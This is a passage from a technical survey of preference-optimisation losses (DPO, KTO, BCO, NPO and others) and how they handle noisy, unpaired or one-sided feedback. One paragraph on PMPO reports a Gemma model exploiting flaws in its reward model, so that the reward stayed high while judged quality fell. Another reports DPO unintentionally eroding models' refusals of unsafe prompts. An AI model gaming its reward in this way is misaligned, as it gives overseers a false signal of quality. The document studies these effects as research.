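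The theorem assumes contradictory labels on the same two outputs, but most public datasets contain only one rating per pair. The model then encounters disagreement indirectly, through similar prompts with opposite labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that such contradictions explain why KTO matched or beat DPO in their experiments, but they did not count them.

### What happens to minority views

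Whether KTO's behaviour is desirable depends on why people disagree. If b contains an error that 40% of raters missed, a model that always gives a is better. If 60% of users like brief answers and 40% like detailed ones, the same training serves the second group badly, and nothing in the labels distinguishes the two situations. Ghosh and colleagues suggest treating the majority label for each example as the truth and every other label as noise. This helps to meet the conditions of their theorem, but it defines minority opinions as errors.

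A symmetric loss also discards the size of the majority. Nishimori and colleagues note that such losses recover the ranking of answers but not the probabilities behind it. Under KTO, a 51–49 split eventually leads to the same result as a 99–1 split, only more slowly, because the factor 2p − 1 makes the initial gradient 49 times smaller. On closely divided questions, early stopping may therefore be the only thing that preserves the minority's answer.

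DPO's log-ratios preserve the size of the majority, but this does not make DPO fair to minorities. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, DPO with β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model gives the minority's answer less than 2% of the time. It would need β = 1 to reproduce the 60–40 split. When DPO favours the minority's answer, it does so because the reference model already did.

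Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as John Rawls's, which gives priority to the worst off. They add that the people who supply feedback may not represent the population, and that users' tastes may converge if models trained this way become widespread. They also say that cheap binary labels make it easier to collect feedback from under-represented groups and to train different models for different users. Ma and colleagues do the latter with models trained for a single user.

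### Which parts of KTO's curve matter?

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested changes to KTO's loss by training Zephyr-SFT for one epoch on UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates.

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
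| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO with log-sigmoid | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| KTO without z0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |

Replacing the sigmoid in KTO with its logarithm gives it the same one-sided curve as DPO, and its scores are then close to DPO's on every test. KTO's lead over DPO in this experiment therefore seems to come almost entirely from the shape of the curve, and little from unpaired training. However, standard KTO did worse on TydiQA than both DPO and the modified KTO.

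The linear loss is also symmetric, so its collapse on BIG-Bench Hard shows that symmetry is not sufficient. Nishimori and colleagues saw a milder version of this with handwritten digits. A linear loss, whose gradient is constant, reached only 77.7% accuracy on clean labels, against 91.2% for the sigmoid.

Removing z0 has a smaller effect, 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. The GSM8K difference could be due to chance. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions, and each score on a test that small has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

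### Why does log-sigmoid work in BCO?

Jung and colleagues report good results with BCO, even though it uses the log-sigmoid curve that performed badly in KTO. The most likely explanation is that the two methods use different baselines. Suppose training has lowered the log-ratios of good outputs to −30 nats and those of bad outputs to −60. KTO's baseline cannot go below zero, so with log-sigmoid and β = 0.1 the good outputs would have a weight of 0.095 and the bad ones 0.0002. Training would then be little more than SFT on the good outputs. BCO's shift would move to the midpoint between the two groups, −45 nats, and give both a weight of 0.018.

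The ordinary sigmoid is less sensitive to a baseline that is too high, because it also reduces the weight on the good outputs, to 0.0045. A log-sigmoid loss may therefore need a baseline that can go negative, while KTO's ordinary sigmoid can work without one. Jung and colleagues' comparison fits this account, since log-loss without the shift performed worse than DPO, and adding the shift closed most or all of the gap.

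The starting models also differed. Jung and colleagues first ran SFT on the preferred answers from the same dataset, whereas Zephyr-SFT was trained on a different one. Jung and colleagues also evaluated their models by win rates instead of reasoning tests, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because log-sigmoid lowered KTO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 too.

Neither comparison includes every combination of curve and baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not try the log-sigmoid with BCO's shift as the baseline, and Jung and colleagues did not try the ordinary sigmoid with it. Training the same model separately with each of the four combinations, on data with a known share of flipped labels, would show how much of KTO's robustness comes from its curve.

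## What happens to the model when bad outputs are pushed down?

When training lowers the probability of a bad output, other outputs must become more likely, because probabilities sum to one. The label does not determine which ones, so the model can replace a bad answer with a worse one and the loss will still fall.

### Where the probability goes

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score z_i, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

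p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

For a particular token y, log p_y = z_y − log Σ_j e^(z_j). The derivative of the last term with respect to z_i is p_i, so the derivative of log p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to its own logit and −p_i with respect to any other. A step of size η that lowers log p_y therefore changes the logits by

−η(1 − p_y) for the bad token y

+η p_i for every other token i.

If the step lowered only the bad token's logit, all other tokens would gain by the same factor. But it also raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the likeliest token gets the biggest boost. The table shows one step with η = 1 for a vocabulary of four tokens:

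| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After pushing D down | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| After pushing A down | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |

When D is the bad token, its probability falls by less than 0.008, but A's rises by 0.083. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, although neither was labelled bad. When A is the bad token, B, C and D all gain probability.

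For small steps, the change in log p_i for any token i other than the bad token y is η(p_i + p_y − Σ_j p_j²), so token i gains probability only if p_i + p_y is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities. That sum is 0.458 in this example, so when D is the bad token, only A gains. Real training steps are far smaller than η = 1, but many small steps in the same direction add up.

Whether a token is pushed up or down, its logit moves in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the token's probability. This factor shrinks to zero as a good token becomes certain, but grows towards 1 as a bad token disappears. Within a bad output, the logit of a token to which the model gave 99% therefore barely moves, while that of a token given 1% moves by almost the full amount. The push falls mainly on unlikely tokens, where it does the most to concentrate probability on the tokens that were already most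 likely.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration the squeezing effect. For a classifier with a softmax output, they prove that pushing down a bad label always lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable other label. The effect on the remaining labels depends on the starting distribution. If all labels start out equally likely, all but the bad one gain equally. If one of the other labels already has nearly all the probability, as is common in language models, the remaining labels all become less likely.

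To look for the effect in language models, they fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset or UltraFeedback. During training they tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings of the good and bad outputs. Under SFT, the average log-probability of the good outputs rose from about −130 to −90. Under DPO, every kind of response they tracked ended up less likely, including the good outputs.

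The missing probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland also recorded the most likely token at each position in the good output, and the combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. These tokens need not form a good answer, because they reflect what the model tended to output before DPO. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason models repeat phrases after too much DPO.

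Their remedy was to run SFT on both the good and the bad outputs first, so that the bad ones were no longer rare when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. By six epochs, the win rate with Claude as the judge had dropped to 54%.

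Squeezing does not require pairs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models how DPO pushes down the bad output as gradient descent with a negative learning rate, and squeezing occurs in that setting even without a good output. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists machine unlearning and GRPO among the other methods that push outputs down this way.

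A pair can even prevent squeezing. Suppose C is the good token and D the bad one, in the same context and with equal weights. Pushing C up lowers every logit in proportion to its token's probability, and pushing D down raises each one by the amount it was lowered, so these changes cancel. This leaves C's logit 1 higher and D's 1 lower. The probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.522, 0.261, 0.213 and 0.003, and those of A and B shrink by the same factor.

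This cancellation requires equal weights and identical contexts. DPO's weights are always equal, but two answers to one prompt share a context only up to the first token where they differ. Ren and Sutherland note that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. Examples with different prompts never share a context, so unpaired training on them lacks even this partial cancellation. If a developer splits pairs and trains with KTO or BCO, the contexts match at first, but the weights generally differ, and some squeezing remains whenever the bad output has the larger weight.

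### When the good output becomes less likely too

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied why DPO often makes good outputs less likely, which they call likelihood displacement. They reduced the problem to one prompt and two single-token answers. After SFT on the good token, they trained with DPO and recorded its largest fall, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Good token | Bad token | Probability of the good token | Some tokens that gained |
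|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

In the last row, the displacement is harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other rows, the good and bad tokens have similar meanings, and probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

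Their explanation starts with how a model computes each logit, as the inner product of the token's vector and a hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the good token's vector minus the bad token's. Suppose each vector is a single number: −2 for Yes, +2 for No and +3 for Never. Training the model to prefer No to Never then moves the hidden state by 2 − 3 = −1, times the step size. A step of size 1 raises the logit of Yes by 2, lowers that of No by 2 and lowers that of Never by 3. The gap between No and Never has widened, as DPO requires, but Yes has gained the most. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the logit of No, so the outcome depends on which change is larger.

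For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for a pair. With H as the sum of the hidden states over all positions in an output, the score is

H_good · H_bad − ‖H_good‖².

They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Good outputs lost more probability in groups with higher scores, in exactly the predicted order, and became more likely in groups with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses.

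Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most of a set of unsafe prompts, sampled two answers to each prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so they used a separate reward model to rank them. DPO then cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the training aimed only to teach refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

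*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* traces the same kind of drop in probability to text that the two outputs share. Suppose "Positive sentiment" is the good answer and "Negative sentiment" is the bad one, and the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 95% after "Positive" and 85% after "Negative". The softmax formula makes the upward push on "sentiment" in the good answer proportional to 0.05, and the downward push in the bad answer proportional to 0.15. If the model represents the two contexts similarly, the downward push outweighs the upward one and "sentiment" becomes less likely after both words.

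An experiment with GPT-2 small fits this account. DPO made the good answer more likely when both answers were single words, but less likely when both ended in "sentiment". Its probability fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement".

The single-word result seems to conflict with the No and Never experiment, but its proof assumes that training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden states fixed. This rules out the hidden-state movement that drives displacement in the theory of Razin and colleagues. "Positive" and "Negative" are also opposites, so they resemble the pairs for which displacement did little harm.

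### What carries over to unpaired losses

Squeezing carries over fully to unpaired training because it comes from the softmax. Gradient entanglement, in which changing one output's probability also changes another's, carries over when a bad output shares phrases with good ones, even if they answer different prompts.

To counter this, an unpaired loss can weight good and bad outputs differently. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* proposes weighting each output in inverse proportion to the length of its gradient, so that a small step on a pair never lowers the good output's probability or raises the bad one's. In the earlier example, where the squared lengths were 1 and 2, the bad output's weight would be 0.71 times the good one's. KTO's λ constants could produce that ratio, but the paper draws no general conclusion about KTO because developers tune these constants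 for each dataset.

DPO compares the two outputs in a pair, so its loss does not change when both log-ratios fall by the same amount. KTO's loss does change, because its baseline cannot go below zero to offset the fall. BCO's shift can go negative, so it partly offsets a shared fall.

The refusal experiment depends on relative labels as well as on DPO. A rater who judged each answer separately would probably mark both refusals as good, and then training would push neither down. Splitting the pairs into single examples would bring the problem back by labelling one refusal in each pair bad. Razin and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether displacement occurs with KTO.

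### Saturation and negative preference optimization

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, such as private information. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which gives each unwanted text a constant gradient weight of −1, as the "unlikelihood" baseline in the DPO paper did. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that under this method the model's general performance soon drops to zero and it starts to write gibberish.

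Their replacement, NPO, deletes the good output from the DPO loss:

L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β r) = (2/β) log(1 + e^(β r))

Apart from the factor 2/β, this is the bad half of the BCO loss with a shift of zero. The derivative with respect to r is 2σ(β r), so the gradient weight is

−2σ(β r).

NPO's weight starts at −1, as in gradient ascent, and moves towards zero as the output becomes less likely. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at −1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

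The table compares the downward push on a bad output with its size at the start of training. It assumes β = 0.1 and a baseline of zero for NPO and KTO, and τ = 0.1 and a prompt for which half the outputs are good for DRO. A negative entry is an upward push.

| Log-ratio | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | −1.15 |
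| −50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −4.37 |

Saturation makes a large difference over a long run. Suppose that a weight of −1 lowers the log-ratio by one nat per step. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it to −1,000 nats and NPO to about −53. After 10,000 steps, the values are −10,000 and about −76. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent.

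On TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget the biographies of some of 200 invented authors, earlier methods struggled to forget 10% of the data. Negative preference optimization (NPO), combined with an ordinary training loss on the biographies to be kept, gave reasonable results when forgetting 50% or more. Models trained this way also gave more readable answers to questions about the forgotten authors. Because of the added loss, these results are weaker evidence about training on bad outputs alone.

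*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO doesn't require the developer to specify what the model should answer instead. This is convenient, but it means the softmax determines which other outputs gain probability, and it favours those that were already likely.

Saturation is also poorly suited to preventing squeezing, because it depends on the log-ratio, whereas squeezing depends on the probability itself. A very unlikely output therefore gets the full push at the start of training, even though squeezing is strongest for such outputs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, finds that DPO's saturation is often too weak to control the push on these easy bad examples. Saturation also cannot restore probability that tokens like B and C have already lost.

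### A KL penalty, and training on bad outputs alone

PMPO instead relies on a penalty, β KL(π_ref‖π), and its effect is easy to see in the logits. For a single position where y is the only bad token, a training step changes the logit of token i in proportion to

(1 − β) p_i + β p_ref,i,

with a further −1 if i is the bad token. At the start, p_i equals p_ref,i and β drops out, so the first step squeezes exactly as it would without a penalty. After that, the sign of 1 − β matters. If β is below 1, a token keeps gaining partly because it is already likely. If β is above 1, the penalty holds back any token that grows too likely.

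A β above 1 is necessary but may not be enough. For a token that is always bad, the earlier condition requires β to exceed 1 divided by the token's share of the reference model's outputs. If B is always bad in the four-token example, that threshold is 3.3. With β = 5, the optimal probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.75, 0.125, 0.1125 and 0.0125. A, C and D are each 25% more likely than under the reference model, so the squeezing seen in the early steps is gone.

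Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried five values of β from 0 to 2 on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. A learned value function labelled each action good or bad. Training on the bad actions alone worked only with β above 1, and without a penalty the model could quickly collapse. Training on the good actions alone worked about equally well at every value, including zero. Training on both generally required a β above 0.5 for the best performance.

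The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, when it was trained on 500,000 chatbot prompts. With a reward model supplying the labels, Gemma could learn from bad answers alone, provided β was above 1. It learned faster from good and bad answers together than from either alone, but this also led it to exploit flaws in the reward model fastest. Partway through training, the reward stayed high while GPT-4's judgements of the answers got worse.

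Their robot experiment is closer to a real log of unpaired feedback, because each recorded situation has one action and one label. The data were 140,000 episodes of a robot arm stacking objects. A value function labelled actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad. Imitating all 140,000 episodes served as an estimate of the KL penalty.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
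| Good actions and imitation | 26 |
| Good actions only | 27 |
| Bad actions and imitation | 77 |
| Good actions, bad actions and imitation | 93 |

The fairest comparison is between the results of 26 and 77, since both methods also imitated the full dataset. Bad labels helped far more than good ones here because most of the data was worth copying once the model had learned which parts to avoid. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong and that it may be smaller in more natural settings.

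### A target or a floor

A loss with a target stops pushing a bad output down once it reaches that target, which for DRO is −9.3 nats with the settings in the saturation table. SPPO also uses squared errors around target values. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* compared methods on Reddit summaries and found that SPPO raised the probability of the good outputs and lowered that of the bad ones, while DPO lowered both.

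Both targets apply to whole outputs, so they don't stop a few tokens from absorbing most of the fall. Afanasyev and Iov add a floor for individual tokens in SLIME, arguing that bad outputs often contain fluent sentences and partly correct reasoning. For each token in a bad output, their loss includes a penalty proportional to

[log(1 + e^(−log p − 1.25))]^2.5.

SLIME's penalty pushes up about 54 times as strongly on a token with a probability of 1% as on one with 50%. SLIME outperformed DPO on two chat benchmarks with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and removing the penalty made the results worse.

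The floor needs only the bad output, so a developer could add it to an unpaired loss. But it does not use the reference model or distinguish mistaken tokens from correct ones. If the one wrong word in an answer has a probability of 1%, the floor raises that word's probability too.

### Wrong answers in reasoning

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so models can train on fresh outputs with reliable right-or-wrong labels. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split this training into two versions, one that rewards only correct answers and one that penalises only wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B with each version and measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

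Penalising wrong answers alone improved Pass@k at every k tested, up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO, which also reward correct answers. Rewarding correct answers alone improved accuracy on the first attempt but reduced Pass@k at higher k, because the answers became less varied.

The softmax rule helps explain why this works without the collapse seen in gradient ascent. Pushing down a bad token raises the probability of every other token when the bad token's probability is above the sum of squared probabilities, which is exactly the average probability of a token sampled from the model. Wrong answers freshly sampled from the model therefore consist largely of likely tokens, and pushing those down spreads probability over the alternatives. As with Dreamer 4, fresh sampling also limits how far mistakes are pushed down, because rare mistakes are seldom sampled again.

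A fixed dataset lacks this limit. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, restore it with a weight. Their method, TOPR, gives a correct answer a constant weight, as in SFT, and multiplies the weight of a wrong answer by

min(1, π(y|x)/μ(y|x)),

where μ is the model that generated the data. A wrong answer that has become 100 times less likely gets 1% of the original push, which matches how often fresh sampling would now produce it. If μ is the reference model and rewards are +1 and −1, the weight on a wrong answer is −0.37 at a log-ratio of −1 and −0.007 at −5. NPO with β = 0.1 still has weights of −0.95 and −0.76 at those points.

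Le Roux and colleagues report that TOPR trains stably without a KL penalty, and that using wrong answers as well as correct ones improves accuracy and data efficiency. But the method needs the probability of each output under the model that generated it, and human-written texts have no such probability.

The baseline matters on old data, as it does in DRO, and Le Roux and colleagues describe its effect as a change in the mix of examples. If correct answers have a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, subtracting a baseline of −0.5 changes these rewards to 1.5 and −0.5. With equal numbers of each in the dataset, training starts as though three-quarters of the examples were correct.

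The effect also depends on which wrong answers are pushed down. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Plausible mistakes are made of more likely tokens, so pushing them down should cause less squeezing. But they also share more text with correct answers, which increases the entanglement that made good outputs less likely under DPO. A developer who uses them therefore has more reason to keep a separate upward push on the correct answers.

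## What if good and bad examples come from different prompts?

In a log of user ratings, the good and bad answers often come from different prompts. Each label then reflects both how good the answer is and how well the model handles that kind of prompt. In paired data, both answers respond to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels when they are compared.

Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well and codes badly. Suppose users rate 1,000 of its writing answers and 1,000 of its coding answers, and give a thumbs-up to 800 of the writing answers and 200 of the coding answers. A classifier given only the prompt can get 80% of these labels right without learning which answers are better.

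KTO and BCO start by pushing every example equally hard, up or down. If the size of that push is 1, the average push is +0.6 on writing answers and −0.6 on coding answers. Each push is the sum of the average for its task and a remainder:

| Example | Push | Average for the task | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good writing | +1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Bad writing | −1 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Good coding | +1 | −0.6 | +1.6 |
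| Bad coding | −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The remainder separates good answers from bad ones within a task. The average is the same for good and bad answers to a task, so it makes bad writing more likely and good code less likely.

Split pairs don't have this problem, because every prompt has one good and one bad output. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept one output per prompt in one experiment and randomly discarded most of the good outputs in others. These experiments hardly test the problem, because the good and bad examples still cover the same mix of prompts if the choice of output is random.

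### When does an equal push cancel?

Pushing every answer to a prompt equally has no effect on average if the answers are fresh samples from the current model. The expected gradient of log π is then zero, as the DRO derivation showed.

Suppose a model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each, and let s be A's logit minus B's. The derivative of log π with respect to s is +½ for A and −½ for B, so equal pushes on equal numbers of A and B cancel. If 90% of the logged answers are A, the average gradient is 0.9 × ½ − 0.1 × ½ = 0.4 times the push. An upward push on every answer then makes A more likely until its probability reaches 90%, its share of the log. A downward push makes A less likely, and the average derivative grows as the model moves further from the log.

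Pushing all responses up equally is therefore SFT on the log, and pushing them all down equally is gradient ascent, the unlearning method that made models write gibberish. In the example, the +0.6 on writing mostly teaches the model to write as it already does. The −0.6 on coding pushes it away from its own code, but the labels don't show what it should write instead. Even if the log consists of the model's own samples, these pushes cancel only at the first step, because the model then changes while the log stays fixed.

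Small samples add random error. With n fresh samples, the average derivative has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 samples. With one sample, the derivative is always +½ or −½, so an upward update raises the probability of whichever answer happens to be in the log. Most logged prompts have only one rating, so any cancellation has to come from similar prompts.

### What Theorem 4.2 shows

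Theorem 4.2 of the KTO paper concerns rewards that differ only by a term h(x), which depends on the prompt. As in the DPO derivation, adding h(x) to the reward of every answer changes neither the Bradley-Terry preferences nor the optimal model. But it does change the value that KTO's formula assigns to a reward,

σ(β(R(x, y) − z0(x))),

if the baseline stays fixed. To prove this, Ethayarajh and colleagues add the same constant c to every reward. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so a positive c raises every value and a negative one lowers every value.

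In the earlier example with β = 1, the easy prompt's answers had rewards of 3 and 2, and the hard prompt's had rewards of 0 and −1. With a baseline of zero, the values are 0.95 and 0.88 for the easy prompt and 0.50 and 0.27 for the hard one. Subtracting 3 from both easy rewards would give both prompts the same values. DPO could not detect the change, because people would still prefer the better answer 73% of the time. Unlike single ratings, paired data therefore cannot show whether users like both answers or neither.

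The theorem doesn't show that KTO trains a better model. It depends on keeping the baseline fixed. If the baseline were the average reward for the prompt, it would rise by h(x) too, and the values would not change. Also, in the theorem the value function takes the reward itself, while in KTO training it takes the log-ratio. In the equation R = β r + β log Z(x), adding h(x) raises R and β log Z(x) by the same amount and does not change r. The original and shifted rewards therefore lead to an optimal model with the same log-ratios and the same KTO loss on any given set of labels.

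Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. That seems unlikely, because the judges compared two answers to the same prompt, where h(x) cancels.

Knowing h(x) can help a developer find tasks a model performs badly on, but it does not help the model choose between answers to a given prompt. Training still has to separate h(x) from the quality of the answer.

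### Reweighting the bad examples

Jung and colleagues' remedy is to give the bad examples the same mix of prompts as the good ones. Let p+(x) be the distribution of prompts with a thumbs-up and p−(x) the distribution of prompts with a thumbs-down. If ℓ(x) is the average loss on bad outputs to prompt x, then

Σ_x p+(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ_x p−(x) · [p+(x)/p−(x)] · ℓ(x).

Multiplying the loss on each bad output by p+(x)/p−(x), a technique called importance sampling, therefore gives the average loss that BCO would have if the bad outputs came from the same prompts as the good ones.

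Nobody knows these two distributions, but Bayes' rule turns their ratio into something a classifier can estimate:

p+(x)/p−(x) = [P(good|x)/P(bad|x)] · [P(bad)/P(good)].

Jung and colleagues assume that good and bad labels are equally common overall, so the second factor is 1 and the weight is the odds that a prompt gets a thumbs-up. In Claude's click log, where 75.7% of ratings were thumbs-up, leaving out the second factor would make every weight 3.1 times too large. A developer can correct this by multiplying the odds by the ratio of bad examples to good ones.

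In the writing and coding example, each bad writing answer gets a weight of 4 and each bad coding answer a weight of ¼. The 200 bad writing answers then count as 800 and the 800 bad coding answers as 200, which balances the pushes within each task. But this cuts coding's share of the total weight from a half to a fifth, even though coding is where the model most needs to improve. The method also needs some overlap between the prompts of good and bad examples, because a kind of prompt that never gets a thumbs-down has no bad examples to reweight.

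The weights also help with the partition function. In the example with one easy and one hard prompt, BCO's logit was correct only with a shift of −2.62 for the easy prompt and +0.38 for the hard one. Weighting bad examples by their prompt's odds of a thumbs-up adds the log of those odds to each required shift. The shifts become −0.22 and −0.09, so one shared shift nearly fits both prompts. If the odds are exact, the trained model gives the better answer about 72% of the time on the easy prompt and 74% on the hard one, compared with 53% and 82% without the weights. The optimum is 73% for both.

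### Testing the weights

To estimate the odds, Jung and colleagues turn each prompt into a vector with a frozen text-embedding model of 137 million parameters and train a logistic regression to predict the label from the vector. Their best version combines eight such classifiers, each trained on a different split of the data.

One experiment varied the share of prompts that had both a good and a bad output. The test used 300 prompts from each of two sources, ShareGPT (conversations shared by chatbot users) and FLAN (a collection of standard language tasks). When only 25% of prompts had both, KTO and unweighted BCO did worse than the SFT model on FLAN, while weighted BCO did better. On ShareGPT, however, the weights helped most when more prompts had both, which is surprising because there should then be less of a mismatch to correct.

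In another experiment, the mismatch came from the data itself. When GPT-3.5's answers in UltraFeedback got a thumbs-up only for a top helpfulness score, conversational prompts had a balanced mix of labels, but FLAN and question-answering prompts had mostly thumbs-down. Jung and colleagues trained StableLM 2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on this data and measured its win rate against GPT-3.5's answers:

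| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 12.18% |
| With the shift | 13.75% |
| With the weights | 14.84% |
| With the shift and weights from one classifier | 14.60% |
| With the shift and weights from eight classifiers | 16.16% |

The gains from the shift and the weights are roughly additive, but with a single classifier, adding the weights to the shift improves the result by less than one point. (The paper's text gives different win rates for the effect of using eight classifiers, 21.59% and 25.09%.) The weights also improved results with answers from two Llama 2 models and with a second base model. KTO did not improve StableLM on either set of Llama answers.

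It is less clear that the weights work by matching the prompts. Jung and colleagues also tried weighting examples by the entropy of the predicted label, which is highest for prompts with an even chance of a thumbs-up. This beat both KTO and unweighted BCO. But in the writing and coding example, thumbs-up rates of 80% and 20% have the same entropy, so both tasks would get the same weight and the mismatch would remain. Some of the benefit may come from giving less weight to prompts whose label is easy to predict.

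A third scheme weights the good examples by p−(x)/p+(x), which gives more weight to prompts that the model handles badly. It gave the best result against the smaller Llama model's answers, but against GPT-3.5's answers it did worse than using no weights. The first version of the BCO paper, from April 2024, introduced the weights, but the 2025 version defines BCO by the cross-entropy loss and the shift alone.

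### Learning a baseline for each prompt

DRO removes the average push by subtracting V(x) from the reward. While the model still matches the reference model, the best-fitting V(x) is the prompt's average reward, which is 0.8 for writing and 0.2 for coding. The gradient weights are then +0.2 and −0.8 for good and bad writing, and +0.8 and −0.2 for good and bad code. These are half the remainders in the first table because DRO's rewards are 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1. Unlike BCO's weights, they give both tasks the same total push.

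Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for assuming that the partition function is the same for every prompt in a batch. The criticism fits KTO's estimated baseline, which all examples in a microbatch share, although the definition gives each prompt its own z0. Even an exact z0 would not remove the average push, because the baseline changes only the size of a push and is zero for every prompt when training starts. A good and a bad output with the same log-ratio therefore get equal and opposite pushes, however often users like answers to that kind of prompt.

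A single V for all prompts recovers the optimal model only if the correct V happens to be the same for each of them. To measure the cost of sharing, Richemond and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on UltraFeedback for 10,000 steps, with PaLM 2 as the judge:

| | One value per batch | Multiple values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate value network | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One network for both | 57.6% | 55.5% |

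With a separate value network, using multiple values instead of one raised the win rate against the SFT model by 4.5 points, and that version won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the single-value version. When the policy and value shared one network, multiple values did slightly worse, so the benefit depends on learning V well. The data could also include several answers to the same prompt, which makes V easier to learn than it would be from a log with one rating per prompt. Differences between prompts may not account for the whole gain, because the paper at one point describes the multiple values as one per token.

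The comparison of DRO with KTO adds its own confounding. To give KTO binary labels, an output is labeled good if its score is above the average for a batch that includes other prompts. Every answer to an easy prompt can then be labeled good and every answer to a hard one bad, whereas DRO uses the scores directly.

### Good examples from one user, bad ones from everyone else

Personalisation makes a mismatch between prompts almost unavoidable. Ma and colleagues' one-user models use other people's texts as bad examples, and people write about different things. Their corrected version of BCO, C-BPO, depends on α, the share of those texts that the target user would also like. They estimate α from how close the users' past texts are in an embedding space, and they keep the corrected loss on bad examples from going below zero.

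C-BPO had the highest ROUGE-1 score on all five writing tasks. The closest competitor was CoPE, which trailed by 0.006 to 0.020. CoPE generates a bad answer to each of the user's own prompts and trains with DPO, so its good and bad examples always share a prompt. These results suggest that suitably corrected unpaired data can compete with artificial pairs on ROUGE-1, which rewards overlap with the words the user wrote.

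Ma and colleagues also varied whose texts served as bad examples. When these came from the users most similar to the target instead of random users, KTO and BCO did much worse. Both methods still did worse than SFT even with the least similar users. C-BPO improved on SFT in every case, most with dissimilar users, and the best α was higher when the users were more similar to the target.

C-BPO's separate moving averages for good and bad rewards mattered most when data was scarce. Without the separate averages, C-BPO did worse than SFT when there were 1.5 bad examples for every good one and little text from the target user.

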